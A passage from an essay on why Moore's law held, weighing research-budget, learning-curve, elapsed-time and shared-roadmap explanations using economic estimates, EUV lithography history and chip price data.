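3. Effort must grow at that same rate to make up for it.

So the growth of S equals β times the growth of A, or:

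**growth of A = growth of S / β**

For chips, β is 6.8% / 35%, or about 0.2, so each doubling of density takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as many researchers as the one before. Density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Compounded over those doublings, a 15% increase comes to nearly 20-fold, which matches the 18-fold rise, allowing for rounding.

Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.4 for the US economy as a whole. Research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity had fallen by a little less than half. At that β, the number of researchers would have to grow more than tenfold to keep growth steady while productivity doubled.

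Chips therefore have unusually mild diminishing returns for each unit of improvement. Their β was the lowest the economists found, apart from one measure for cotton. Research productivity still fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, by 6.8% a year against about 5%, because chips improved so much faster. They improved twofold every two years, while total factor productivity grew by only about 3% over the same period.

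The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), which presented the result to a wider audience, said creativity in the semiconductor industry appeared to be slowing down. The β estimates suggest almost the opposite. Bloom and colleagues argued that demand for better chips was strong enough to justify expanding research very fast despite its falling productivity.

The comparison with the whole economy is rough, because a doubling of transistor density is worth much less than a doubling of everything the economy can produce from its workers and machines. The estimate of β also depends on the measure of chip progress. By Chris Mack's estimates, transistors per dollar grew by only about a fifth a year in the decade to 2015. With the same growth in research effort, that rate would give a β of about 0.35, so the figure of 0.2 doesn't automatically apply to forecasts of price-performance.

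The formula also implies that the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast research grows, not on how much of it there is. If the industry permanently doubled its research and then let it grow at the usual 6.8% a year, progress would be twice as fast at first. But engineers would reach the harder problems sooner, and density growth would drift back to 35% a year. Density would end up 2^5, or 32, times what it would otherwise have been, a lead of ten years at the usual pace.

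### Short-run and long-run λ

All of this assumes that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues chose this value partly because their measure of effort already allows for weaker recruits if firms pay them less, since R&D spending then rises by less than the number of researchers. There was also no consensus on a better value. Most economists who use another value choose a lower one, because researchers duplicate one another's work, but Michael Kremer had considered a value above 1, on the grounds that researchers benefit from one another's ideas.

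As a check, they repeated the calculations with λ = 0.75. Research productivity in chips then fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, and β would be about 0.15. They pointed out that productivity would still trend downward even if the growth of research effort were halved, which they called an extreme adjustment. A λ of 0.14 is far more extreme, since it would cut the effective growth of effort by 86%. Research productivity would still fall, but by only about 1% a year.

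They also suggested that λ might differ between the short run and the long run. Doubling research within a single year could well cause a lot of duplication and force firms to hire less talented people. These problems should be milder if the increase is gradual. For example, universities can train more engineers when firms want them year after year, and a growing industry can open new lines of research instead of putting more teams on the old ones.

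This remark implies that both sides of the dispute over steady budgets could be partly right. A skipped year might be very expensive to make up quickly, as the low-λ view predicts, even if decades of growth in research were still essential to keep Moore's law going. An estimate of λ from yearly ups and downs would then be misleading about what happens if research stops growing for 20 years.

The working paper's chip data provide no evidence on whether λ is 1 for chips, because Bloom and colleagues set progress at 35% in every year. The paper shows what β must be if λ is 1.

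Paul Romer won a Nobel prize for his work on ideas and economic growth. His 1990 model implied that more researchers would mean permanently faster growth, but in a 2018 interview he accepted that something had to offset the great rise in research. He said it could be a short-run adjustment cost that makes it hard to speed up the flow of ideas, or a "fishing-out effect", in which each discovery leaves fewer to be made.

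However, the disruption of hiring and training researchers could not explain the chip record by itself. If that were the only problem with adding researchers, an industry that expands by 6.8% every year would lose about the same share of its effort to disruption each year. The rest of its effort would still grow, so progress should get faster and faster. For progress to stay steady during an 18-fold rise in effort, either the crowding must be permanent or the problems must get harder. The evidence that sudden cuts and rehiring hurt firms is mostly about disruption, so it does little to explain the long-run trend.

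### Percentage gains and fixed gains

The best-known critique of the paper is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a long 2021 essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. They objected that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues defined an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. For example, a design that needs 10% fewer components for each transistor lets about 11% more transistors fit on a chip, however many fit before.

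But an idea could instead be defined as something that adds a fixed *number* of transistors. The critics calculated that the number added each year was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each one was adding about 64,000 times as many transistors. Ideas had become much easier to find by that definition.

*Must-Read*, a note from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, makes a similar point. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and the note suggests it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes about 25 times as many researchers as the first did.

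The two definitions correspond to different values of β in the research equation. If ideas add a fixed percentage and researchers find them at a constant rate, β is 0. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, the percentage gain shrinks in proportion as chips improve, and β is 1. The estimate for chips is 0.2, between the two. Adding a given percentage of transistors became harder (the 18-fold fall), while adding a given number became much easier (the 64,000-fold rise), so the two figures are consistent. For the whole economy, a β of 3.4 means that progress became harder by both definitions.

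Guzey and colleagues printed a reply from Bloom and colleagues in an appendix to their essay. Bloom and colleagues wrote that ideas have no natural unit, so they had asked whether *exponential growth* was getting harder to achieve. If some technologies improve only linearly while research grows exponentially, that strengthens their case.

In another appendix, the critics accept that the definition of an idea does not affect the narrower question of whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth. Answering that question requires only the number of researchers and the rate of growth.

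That is also the question that matters for forecasts of computing, because a buyer who expects the same budget to buy twice as much computing in a few years is counting on percentage growth. The critics' point about definitions does not weaken the claim that Moore's law needed growing research budgets, though they have a good case against the paper's title and against popular articles that suggest the world is running out of original ideas.

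Their criticism of the figures for the whole economy is stronger. According to official statistics, US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Technology is unlikely to have gone backwards in that decade. The estimate of 3.4 is therefore unreliable, but the gap between the economy and chips is too wide to be only measurement error. With research effort growing by 4.3% a year, a β of 0.2 for the economy would require productivity growth of more than 20% a year.

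### Could better measurement reverse the result?

Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that the 18-fold figure was fragile, using four adjustments.

| Adjustment | Rise in relevant research that remains |
|---|---|
| Count only semiconductor research, as in the narrow estimate | 8-fold |
| Assume half of that now goes to other uses, such as solar cells and sensors | 4-fold |
| Assume the average researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas, because the best talent went into software | none |
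| Assume older, more bureaucratic firms make each idea twice as hard to find and put into production | a fall by half |

The talent adjustment has the largest effect on the critics' result but little support. The critics supposed that the typical chip researcher had slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%. They took the fourfold loss of ideas from a study of mathematically gifted young people, in which the most able group was about six times as likely to obtain a patent as a slightly less able one. That study is weak evidence about the output of a whole industry. The critics also argued that pay varies less than ability, so dividing by wages does not fully correct for a loss of talent. That may well be true, though Ricón thought competition would keep pay closer to performance in the chip industry than in universities.

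All four adjustments also push in the same direction, and a fuller list would include some that push the other way. For example, engineers in 2014 had far better computers, design software and measuring instruments than engineers in 1971, which should have made them more productive. If so, the underlying problems got more than 18 times harder.

The critics' final figure implied that the research needed to double transistor counts had stayed constant. They called this implausible and said the exercise showed how much the estimate leaves out. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really thought that the same number of equally good researchers had worked on Moore's law in 1975 and in 2005. The two sides agree on the direction of the trend but disagree about its size.

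The economist Matt Clancy reached a similar conclusion in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in his newsletter, What's New Under the Sun. He granted that chip research has aims besides packing in more transistors, such as saving power. But if those aims were the whole explanation, the share of research devoted to transistor counts would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015, which he found implausible.

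Semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's total in 1970 to 8% by 2010, according to Bloom and colleagues. The narrow estimate already accounts for this shift and still shows an eightfold rise in research across the industry. For research on transistor counts not to have grown, its share of semiconductor research would have had to fall to about an eighth of its 1971 level.

An error that understated progress by the same amount each year could not explain the measured fall in research productivity either. In the published article, Bloom and colleagues pointed out that research effort in the fields they studied tended to double every 10 to 15 years. If research productivity had been constant, the true growth rate of each technology would also have had to double every 10 to 15 years, and a constant error could not hide such an acceleration.

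The size of the rise still matters for forecasts, because it determines β. With λ = 1, the eightfold estimate gives a β of 0.14 and the 26-fold estimate gives 0.22. If the critics are right that half of the narrow total is irrelevant, the rise is fourfold and β is about 0.09. These three values reflect the uncertainty better than the Intel-only figures do, and none of them is close to zero.

Chip research may have become less productive partly because the industry lost talent to software and grew more bureaucratic, neither of which has much to do with how advanced chips are. If these causes explain a large part of the decline, β is lower than it looks, and new firms or better management could restore some productivity. Reorganisation will not help for long, however, if engineers are running out of easier ways to fit more transistors on a chip.

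Ricón also pointed out that although today's problems are obviously harder than those of 1971, today's tools are better, and he could find no good reason why difficulty should grow faster than the power of the tools. The research equation doesn't provide one either. β summarises how the two have balanced so far, and that balance could change when the industry moves to a different kind of transistor or runs into a physical limit.

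### What happens if research stops growing

The chip estimates end in 2014. The best rough guide to the years since is the research effort of US-headquartered chip firms, which grew by about 4.4% a year between 2001 and 2024 if skilled wages rose by 3% a year. That is slower than the 6.8% of the earlier period. With a β of 0.2, growth of 4.4% can sustain long-run density growth of only about 22% a year, or a doubling roughly every three years instead of every two.

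That figure has two large caveats. Research in Taiwan, South Korea and China may have grown faster than in the United States, and density growth would take decades to settle at the lower rate. US firms' R&D rose by about a tenth in 2025, and if that continued, research effort would again grow by between 6% and 7%. On this view, the AI boom is helping to sustain Moore's law by paying for more researchers.

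Bloom and colleagues compared the situation to that of the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If an industry holds its research effort flat, its progress will slow.

The steady-budget view also implies some slowdown, but a much smaller one. If λ is 0.14, β is about 0.03, and the growth rate falls by only 2% with each doubling of density if research effort stays flat, compared with 13% if λ is 1. Both views imply that keeping the growth rate constant takes about 15% more researchers for every doubling. They differ on how much progress is lost if the industry does not hire those researchers.

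A company that freezes its research budget usually freezes it in dollars, which is harsher than keeping effort flat. If salaries rise by 3% a year, the same budget will pay for about a quarter fewer researchers after ten years.

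## The view that progress follows time, production or a shared schedule

In both the steady-budget view and the growing-budget view, this year's research produces this year's progress. In other explanations, the current budget matters less. Progress might take a certain number of years because some steps cannot be hurried, or it might come from experience making chips. Or the industry might agree on a timetable and then do whatever research is needed to meet it.

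### Steps that cannot be hurried

The purest version of the elapsed-time view sets both λ and β to zero in the research equation, so growth is constant regardless of spending, which is absurd if the budget is zero. A more sensible version holds that research needs some minimum of people and money, and that anything beyond this adds very little. This resembles the steady-budget view, but the two differ on lost time. With a low λ, an industry that skips a year can catch up by spending much more, whereas if every step has to wait for the one before it, no budget can make up the year.

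The best-known case of slow development in the chip industry is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography machines can print finer patterns with light of shorter wavelengths. When ASML was founded in 1984, the industry was using light of 436 nanometres, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), the company's own history of the technology. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The main dates come from that history and a longer one, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

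| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presents the first images to a sceptical audience |
| 1992 | Intel approves $200 million for research on the method |
| 1997 | Intel forms a consortium with US national laboratories, and ASML starts its own programme |
| 2006 | ASML ships its first prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State |
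| 2010 | ASML ships a pre-production machine to Samsung; the price has reached $120 million |
| 2013 | ASML ships its first production machine |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with chips made by EUV |

The first products came 33 years after the first images. In 2019 Jos Benschop, who had led ASML's programme from the start, admitted that he had once expected volume production in 2006.

Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV lithography machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with almost flawless mirrors. A laser makes the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin every second. The first prototype took more than 21 hours to expose a single wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*, while a factory needs more than a hundred wafers an hour.

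Most of the later delay came from the light source, which had to reach about 250 watts. Its developer, Cymer, reported 40 to 55 watts in early 2013, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab*. A year later Nanowerk (2014) put the power in actual lithography machines at only 10 to 15 watts, even though companies and governments had already spent $15 billion to $20 billion on EUV.

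Some of the work also had to happen in order. Chipmakers could not learn to use the machine until they had one. They then had to adapt their masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), light-sensitive chemicals and design software to it, and changing one of these affected the others. Benschop said chipmakers still needed one or two process nodes after the launch to master the technology.

But many of the delays had little to do with steps that cannot be hurried. In 1986 Bell Laboratories proposed a similar method to the US government, and reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres. Chipmakers went below that size in the early 2000s. The US Department of Energy cut off its EUV programme in the 1990s, and Intel had to step in to keep the researchers together. Chip sales then fell by 32% in the crash of 2001, which squeezed research budgets.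 The US government also kept Japanese toolmakers out of the Intel-led consortium, whose former head later wrote that this had prevented strong competition.

Extra effort also seems to have helped. Laser Focus World reported that development sped up in 2011, when ASML took more responsibility for the light source and put more resources into it. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed about $6 billion to ASML in return for shares and further work on EUV. Nobody knows how quickly the technology would have arrived with that kind of support in 1990, so the 33 years it took are an upper limit on the time it needed.

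In the mid-1990s, the industry officially forecast that chipmakers would need a new kind of lithography by 2005 to keep up with Moore's law. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography missed that date by 14 years, but Moore's law continued past 2005 because engineers found ways to print finer patterns with the older deep ultraviolet light, mainly by using more steps. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines and nine with EUV.

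The old method's success helped delay EUV by making it less urgent. EUV is good evidence that a single invention can take decades, but it gives little reason to think that waiting sets the pace of the whole industry, because chipmakers could spend more on another route when one was blocked. The substitute made manufacturing slower and more expensive, so the delay may have hurt price-performance more than density.

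### Learning by making more

Wright's law offers a different reason for steady progress. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that planes became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. In its general form, the law is:

**unit cost = B × X^(−w)**

X is cumulative production (all the units ever made), B is a constant, and w measures how strongly experience reduces cost. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

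The law does not mention time, but it produces a steady trend over time if production grows exponentially:

1. Let cumulative production grow at a rate *g*, so that X = X₀ × e^(gt), where t is time in years.
2. Putting this into Wright's law gives unit cost = B × (X₀ × e^(gt))^(−w).
3. This equals (B × X₀^(−w)) × e^(−wgt).

The part in the first brackets is constant, so cost falls exponentially at a rate of w × g. If production grows by 40% a year and w is 0.5, cost falls by 20% a year (both continuously compounded). A plot of cost against time on a logarithmic scale would be a straight line, as with Moore's law, even though the fall was caused by growing production rather than by the passage of time.

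On a strict reading of Wright's law, research budgets would not affect cost, but a slump in production would slow its fall. Suppose cumulative production normally rises by 40% a year, again with w = 0.5, so that cost falls by about 15% a year. If factories make only half the planned number of units one year, cumulative production rises by 20% and cost falls by about 9%.

This could apply within one process node, since a factory that has made millions of chips of one kind will have found many causes of defects. It is harder to apply to the move to the next node. More practice with deep ultraviolet machines, for example, would not have turned one into an EUV machine. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only the cheaper manufacture of a fixed design and left out improvements from new designs.

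Supporters of the law can reply that cumulative production is a proxy for all the effort that goes into a product, including research. This makes the law more plausible, but it then no longer competes with the views about research. Chip sales pay for chip research, so an industry that has sold far more chips has usually also done far more research. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that a formula containing only production will attribute the effects of research to production. The usual remedy is to add a separate term for research, which works only if research and production have grown at different rates.

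Falling prices can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose cost falls by 20% a year for reasons unrelated to production, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.5%. Production then grows by 30% a year, and a researcher who fits Wright's law to the data will find a w of 20/30, or 0.67, even though the true value is zero. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that ignoring outside innovation generally makes learning look stronger than it is, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019).

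### A contest between the formulas

One way to choose between time and production is to compare their forecasts. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison for 62 technologies, from transistors and memory chips to aluminium and beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years and included both production and inflation-adjusted unit cost.

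They compared six formulas:

| Formula | What determines unit cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | The passage of time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before |
| Goddard | The current year's production (economies of scale) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

"Moore" here means any exponential fall in cost over time, at whatever rate suits the technology.

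Nagy and colleagues tested each formula by hindcasting. They fitted it only to data up to some past year, forecast the costs of later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year and target year gave them 37,745 errors to analyse.

Wright's formula did best, and Moore's was close behind. Moore's errors grew slightly faster over longer forecasts, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula was worse at short range, which suggests that experience matters, not just the size of current production. But it was not much worse, so economies of scale probably matter too.

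The five formulas that Nagy and colleagues ranked were about equally accurate in practice. The reported error rates imply that a typical ten-year forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 with any of them. The researchers dropped a sixth formula, Nordhaus's combination of time and production, because its forecasts had large and erratic errors even though it fitted past data well. They took this as a sign that learning is hard to separate from other causes of progress.

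Devendra Sahal had suggested the explanation for this near-tie decades earlier. If cost falls at a rate *m* and production grows at a rate *g*, Wright's law will fit with *w* = *m*/*g*, whatever is causing the cost to fall. This reverses the derivation above. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of *w* were close to *m*/*g*.

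A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one formula predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount, so the two probably use much the same information. These results are therefore useful for forecasting, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if an industry kept producing and stopped its research.

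### Moore's law as a target

The third explanation is that chipmakers made Moore's law come true by planning around it. To move to smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs lithography machines, masks, chemicals and inspection tools that all work at the new size, and these come from different companies. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it is ready three years early, and loses its customers if it is three years late. So each company has good reason to aim for the date when it expects the others to be ready.

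According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer 2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, the industry's shared schedule was partly deliberate. Moore used the law to push his own engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. Because Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment, he and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up the national and later international technology roadmaps, which laid out the technologies the industry would need and when it would need them. The forecast that a new kind of lithography had to be ready by 2005 came from the international roadmap.

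Competition helped to keep chipmakers on schedule. Most American firms developing 64-kilobit memory chips tried to include techniques meant for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms mainly improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. The American firms lost much of the market by trying to move ahead of the schedule. Before there was foreign competition, the whole generation of chips might have come out late.

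A shared target would explain why research grew at just the right rate to keep chip density growing at a steady rate. If firms are determined to double density every two years, they will expand research by as much as that takes, which is about 7% a year.

Research still has a large role under a shared schedule, because firms have to hire the extra people and will miss the target if they cannot afford to. A schedule explains how thousands of separate decisions fitted together, but it does not show that progress would have continued on smaller budgets. Deadlines also have limits, since the EUV machine came 14 years after the roadmap's date even though much of the industry worked towards it.

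A roadmap may also follow progress instead of leading it, because the people who write it know what laboratories are already developing. The last point on Moore's 1965 graph was a product that Fairchild had not yet released, and Moore later said his position gave him a year or two's advance knowledge of the industry. Forecasts by such people should be fairly accurate even if nobody treats them as targets.

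### A law that changed to fit

The long agreement between Moore's law and the facts is less impressive than it looks, because the law itself changed. Moore's 1965 article was mainly about economics. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon but makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the chip, so at any given time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost per component. Moore plotted how that number had changed, using only five points, and extended the trend to predict 65,000 components by 1975, which turned out to be quite accurate.

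In 1975 Moore forecast that growth in the number of components per chip would slow in about 1980. Part of the earlier growth had come from designers learning to waste less of the chip's area, and he expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to use up the remaining gains by then. But the new memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost at once. Moore was right about the new rate, but because it began earlier than he expected, chips in the late 1970s had fewer components than he had predicted.

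Moore's 1975 graph also showed no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find products from those years that came close to what was technically possible. Leaving out simpler chips was reasonable for a graph of the most complex chips that factories could make economically. But in 1977 his partner Robert Noyce reproduced the graph for a wider public in *Science* and *Scientific American* without making the omission clear. Readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth. The line would have been much less regular if the graph had included typical chips from the missing years.

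The quantity that Moore's law measured also changed. It was first the number of components per chip at the lowest cost, but by the early 1980s people often applied the law to the density of memory chips, and later to the number of transistors in a processor and even to processing speed. People have stated the doubling time as one year, 18 months or two years, while memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s took about 26 months to double in density. The law is hard to violate when it can cover such different rates, since doubling every year gives a 1,024-fold increase over ten years and doubling every 26 months gives about a 25-fold increase.

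These revisions mostly concern the first 15 years. The pace was much steadier from the late 1970s, when the industry also settled on standard products and manufacturing methods. This timing fits the idea of a shared target fairly well. In 2005 Moore said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." If so, the law cannot have been self-fulfilling before 1975, when it needed the most correction.

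The steadier pace may have other causes, however. Standard products make progress easier to measure, and a larger industry with more firms is less likely to stall when one of them gets into trouble.

### Fitting chip progress to years and to spending

In December 2025 a dispute over AI forecasting led to an informal test of these ideas on chips. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, elifland, bhalstead and colleagues (2025) had published a new version of their model, which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability. One input is the trend that the research organisation METR found in the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The model converts this trend over time into a trend over "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so it forecasts slower AI progress if growth in computing slows.

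A commenter on the post objected that a straight line over calendar time would be a better guide, at least until investment stopped altogether or AI began to speed up its own development dramatically. The commenter argued that anyone who made a similar adjustment for semiconductors in 1990 would have forecast badly. To support this, the commenter had the AI model Claude plot chip progress up to 2010 against different measures. Current revenue plus investment fit fairly poorly, cumulative investment fit notably better, and the calendar year fit slightly better still. Shifting the investment figures by three years made no important difference.

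Another participant asked why. If a massive rise or fall in investment would break the trend, shouldn't a moderate one bend it?

The first commenter guessed that work that has to happen in sequence matters a lot. Some influences speed progress up and others slow it down, and they roughly cancel unless one becomes very large. For example, problems get harder, but better computers help engineers design better chips.

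In the research equation, if λ is low, a moderate cut in research barely slows progress, while a complete stop still halts it. But even a thousandfold increase in research would make progress only about 2.6 times as fast with λ = 0.14.

If λ is 1 and the industry cuts research by 20% for a single year, density ends up about 7% below its trend. Density rises about a millionfold over 40 years of doubling every two years, and nobody would notice a 7% dip on a chart with that range. A straight line over several decades is therefore weak evidence against a strong response to research in any one year.

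On the growing-budget view, the poor fit of current spending isn't very surprising either. With λ = 1 and rising difficulty, density is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, which is about 5 for chips. This has the same form as Wright's law, with research in place of production. Cumulative research should therefore fit better than current research, as the commenter found for investment. But total investment is only a rough measure of research effort, since much of it pays for factories.

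A participant in the exchange noticed that each doubling of cumulative investment had brought more progress in later years than in earlier ones, which seemed to contradict rising difficulty. This may be because the data leave out investment made before the first recorded year. Suppose investment has grown by 10% a year for a long time, but the data start with a value of 1. By the second year, the recorded total is 2.1, more than double the first year's, although the true total has risen by only 10%. Early doublings in the data therefore come too quickly and seem to bring little progress, even though the progress from each true doubling could have been constant throughout.

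Calendar years fit the data better than cumulative investment did, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. We know the year exactly, while investment figures miss some companies, include irrelevant work and may put spending in the wrong year. These errors can make the calendar fit better even if investment is the real cause. The test also stopped in 2010, when the original version of Moore's law was faltering. The commenter thought cumulative investment would have fit better after 2010, but only because investment slowed in response to the end of the trend.

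### Why only breaks in the trend can settle it

Behind all these comparisons is a problem that statisticians call multicollinearity, which means that the possible causes move together so closely that the data cannot separate them. Suppose chip density grows by 35% a year, research effort by 7% and production by 25% (the last figure is invented). All the following formulas then fit perfectly:

- Density grows by 35% a year because time passes.
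- Density grows as the fifth power of research effort, and 5 × 7% = 35%.
- Half the growth comes from time and half from production. That is 17.5% a year plus 0.7 × 25%.

More years of the same smooth growth would not help distinguish the three formulas, because each new year would fit all of them equally well. Growth in real data is never perfectly smooth, but when the deviations are small, measurement errors can easily determine which formula fits best.

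The formulas give different answers once one of the causes departs from its trend. The table shows roughly what each view implies for progress in a year when either research or production falls to half its usual level and the other stays the same. It ignores delays between research and products.

| View | Research halves | Production halves |
|---|---|---|
| Steady budgets (λ = 0.14) | About 9% less progress | No change |
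| Growing budgets (λ = 1) | Half the progress | No change |
| Elapsed time | Little change, if enough people remain for the essential steps | No change |
| Production | No change | About half the progress |
| Shared schedule | A delay, unless firms spend more later to meet the deadline | No change, if firms keep to the deadline |

Large breaks in production are rare. Nagy and colleagues noted that annual production seldom fell much in their 62 technologies. The Second World War is an exception. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses it to separate the effects of experience and time. The US government ordered the weapons it needed at the front whether or not they had become cheaper, which largely removes the problem of low prices causing high sales. Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, rather than following a smooth exponential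 trend.

They collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost data on more than 500 military products. In one of the clearest examples, Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

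Across all the data, experience and a general time trend each accounted for roughly half the fall in costs. The experience effect varied widely between products. If chips behaved the same way, neither Moore's law nor Wright's law would fully explain their progress, and a surge in demand would speed up progress by less than Wright's law alone predicts.

However, most of these products were fixed designs that factories made for only a few years, so the result applies better to making a given chip more cheaply than to inventing the next process node. Lafond and colleagues also could not tell whether experience reduced costs directly or through research that expanded along with production. Separating those two causes requires cases where research departs from its trend while production continues. In the chip industry, this has happened mainly to individual firms and national programmes.

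## Has chip progress been steadier than progress elsewhere?

All three explanations assume that chip progress has been steady. Transistors did shrink at a fairly regular pace for about four decades, but the speed and price of the chips people bought changed much less regularly.

### Size, speed and performance

*A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai 2011) records when Intel adopted each of 14 generations of manufacturing equipment between 1971 and 2008. Over that time, the length of a transistor fell 222-fold, from 10 micrometres to 0.045. By Pillai's dates, it shrank by about 12% a year from 1971 to 1989 and by about 16% a year from 1989 to 2007.

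The interval between new process nodes has varied. According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018), the industry introduced a node about every three years until the mid-1990s, and then one every two years. Intel kept to two years until its 14 nm node in 2014, but its next node was taking nearly four years. If each node had exactly doubled density, these intervals would mean density growth of 26%, then 41%, then 19% a year. Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate, which leaves out this variation.

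Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose rapidly until about 2004 and then stalled. After Dennard's scaling rule broke down, faster chips would have overheated without expensive cooling. Chipmakers instead used their extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up a task only when programmers can split it into parts that run at the same time.

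Flamm measured the effect with standard tests that run one task at a time. Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year on the integer tests (such as compressing video) from 1995 to 2000, by about 33% a year from 2000 to 2004, and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. On tests with heavier mathematics, the gains fell from 64% to 25% a year.

### Why processors sped up and then slowed down

Pillai found a similar pattern over a longer period. The performance of Intel's processors grew by 28% a year from 1971 to 1989, 50% from 1990 to 2000 and 23% from 2001 to 2008.

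Smaller transistors make a processor faster in two ways. Each one switches faster, and more of them fit on the chip, so it can do more at once. Pillai's model combines the two effects:

**performance = T^a / L**

L is the length of a transistor, T is the number of transistors, and *a* measures how well designers turn extra transistors into speed. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, so in the model it is most profitable to keep the chip's area constant. Halving L then quadruples T and raises performance by a factor of 2^(1 + 2a).

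Pillai estimated *a* at 0.53 in the first period, 0.78 in the 1990s and 0.14 after 2000. Halving the length of a transistor therefore made a processor about 5.9 times as fast in the 1990s, but only about 2.4 times as fast after 2000. Intel kept adopting new equipment about every two years but gained less speed from each generation, partly because its new multicore designs used the extra transistors less effectively.

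Pillai credited the earlier speed-up mostly to the equipment makers, because the average time between Intel's adoptions had fallen from 4.35 years to 2.1. This is less convincing, because Pillai assumed that every generation shrinks transistors by the same factor, but most of Intel's steps before 1990 were larger than its later ones. The rate of shrinking rose by only about a third, while better use of the transistors added about a quarter. Together these explain almost all of the speed-up, so Intel's designers deserve a good share of the credit.

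Intel was also catching up with the makers of memory chips. Flamm calculates that in 1991 it started using new nodes three years later than they did, but that by 1997 it had closed the gap. The whole industry did move from a three-year to a two-year cycle, though, which Flamm attributes to the roadmap that SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored to speed up new manufacturing technology.

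### Cost and price

Like Mack, Flamm calculates the cost of a transistor by multiplying the cost of processing each unit of silicon area by the area the transistor takes up. If processing costs stay constant and each new node halves that area, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year when nodes arrive every three years and by almost 30% a year when they arrive every two. For decades, chipmakers kept processing costs nearly constant by moving to larger silicon wafers. The last such move was in about 2002, and the next one, planned for the 22 nm node, never happened. By Intel's figures, the cost of processing each square millimetre rose by 5–8% a year from 2002 to 2012 and by 14% a year over the next two years.

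Prices also began to fall more slowly. The table shows how fast they fell each year, according to indexes that Flamm compiled or built. His own index for Intel is hedonic, meaning it uses statistics to estimate what buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, which lets him compare different chips.

| Yearly fall in price | Late 1990s | Early 2000s | Late 2000s | Early 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
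| Memory chips (several indexes) | 33–46% (1995–99) | 24–32% (1999–2005) | 27–38% (2005–11) | between a 14% fall and a 2% rise (2011–16) |
| Microprocessors, official US index | 50% (1995–99) | 49% (1999–2004) | 11% (2007–11) | 3% (2011–15) |
| Intel desktop processors, Flamm's index | 73% (1998–2001) | 50% (2001–04) | 37% (2006–09) | 3% (2010–14) |

Memory prices fell unevenly from the 1970s to the 1990s. The price of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, fell by about 45% a year from 1974 to 1985, by 25% a year in the next five years and by only 17% a year from 1990 to 1995. Flamm links the slower decline after 1985 to trade disputes over Asian memory chips, so the change in prices is weak evidence about the technology.

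Even a company's own cost figures can be hard to interpret. In 2012 Intel showed investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by 28–30% a year between 2004 and 2007 and then more slowly, by about 18% a year. In 2015 it put the 2004–2007 fall at only 16–18% a year and showed the decline speeding up after 2012. Flamm thinks the figures changed because Intel had switched from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density.

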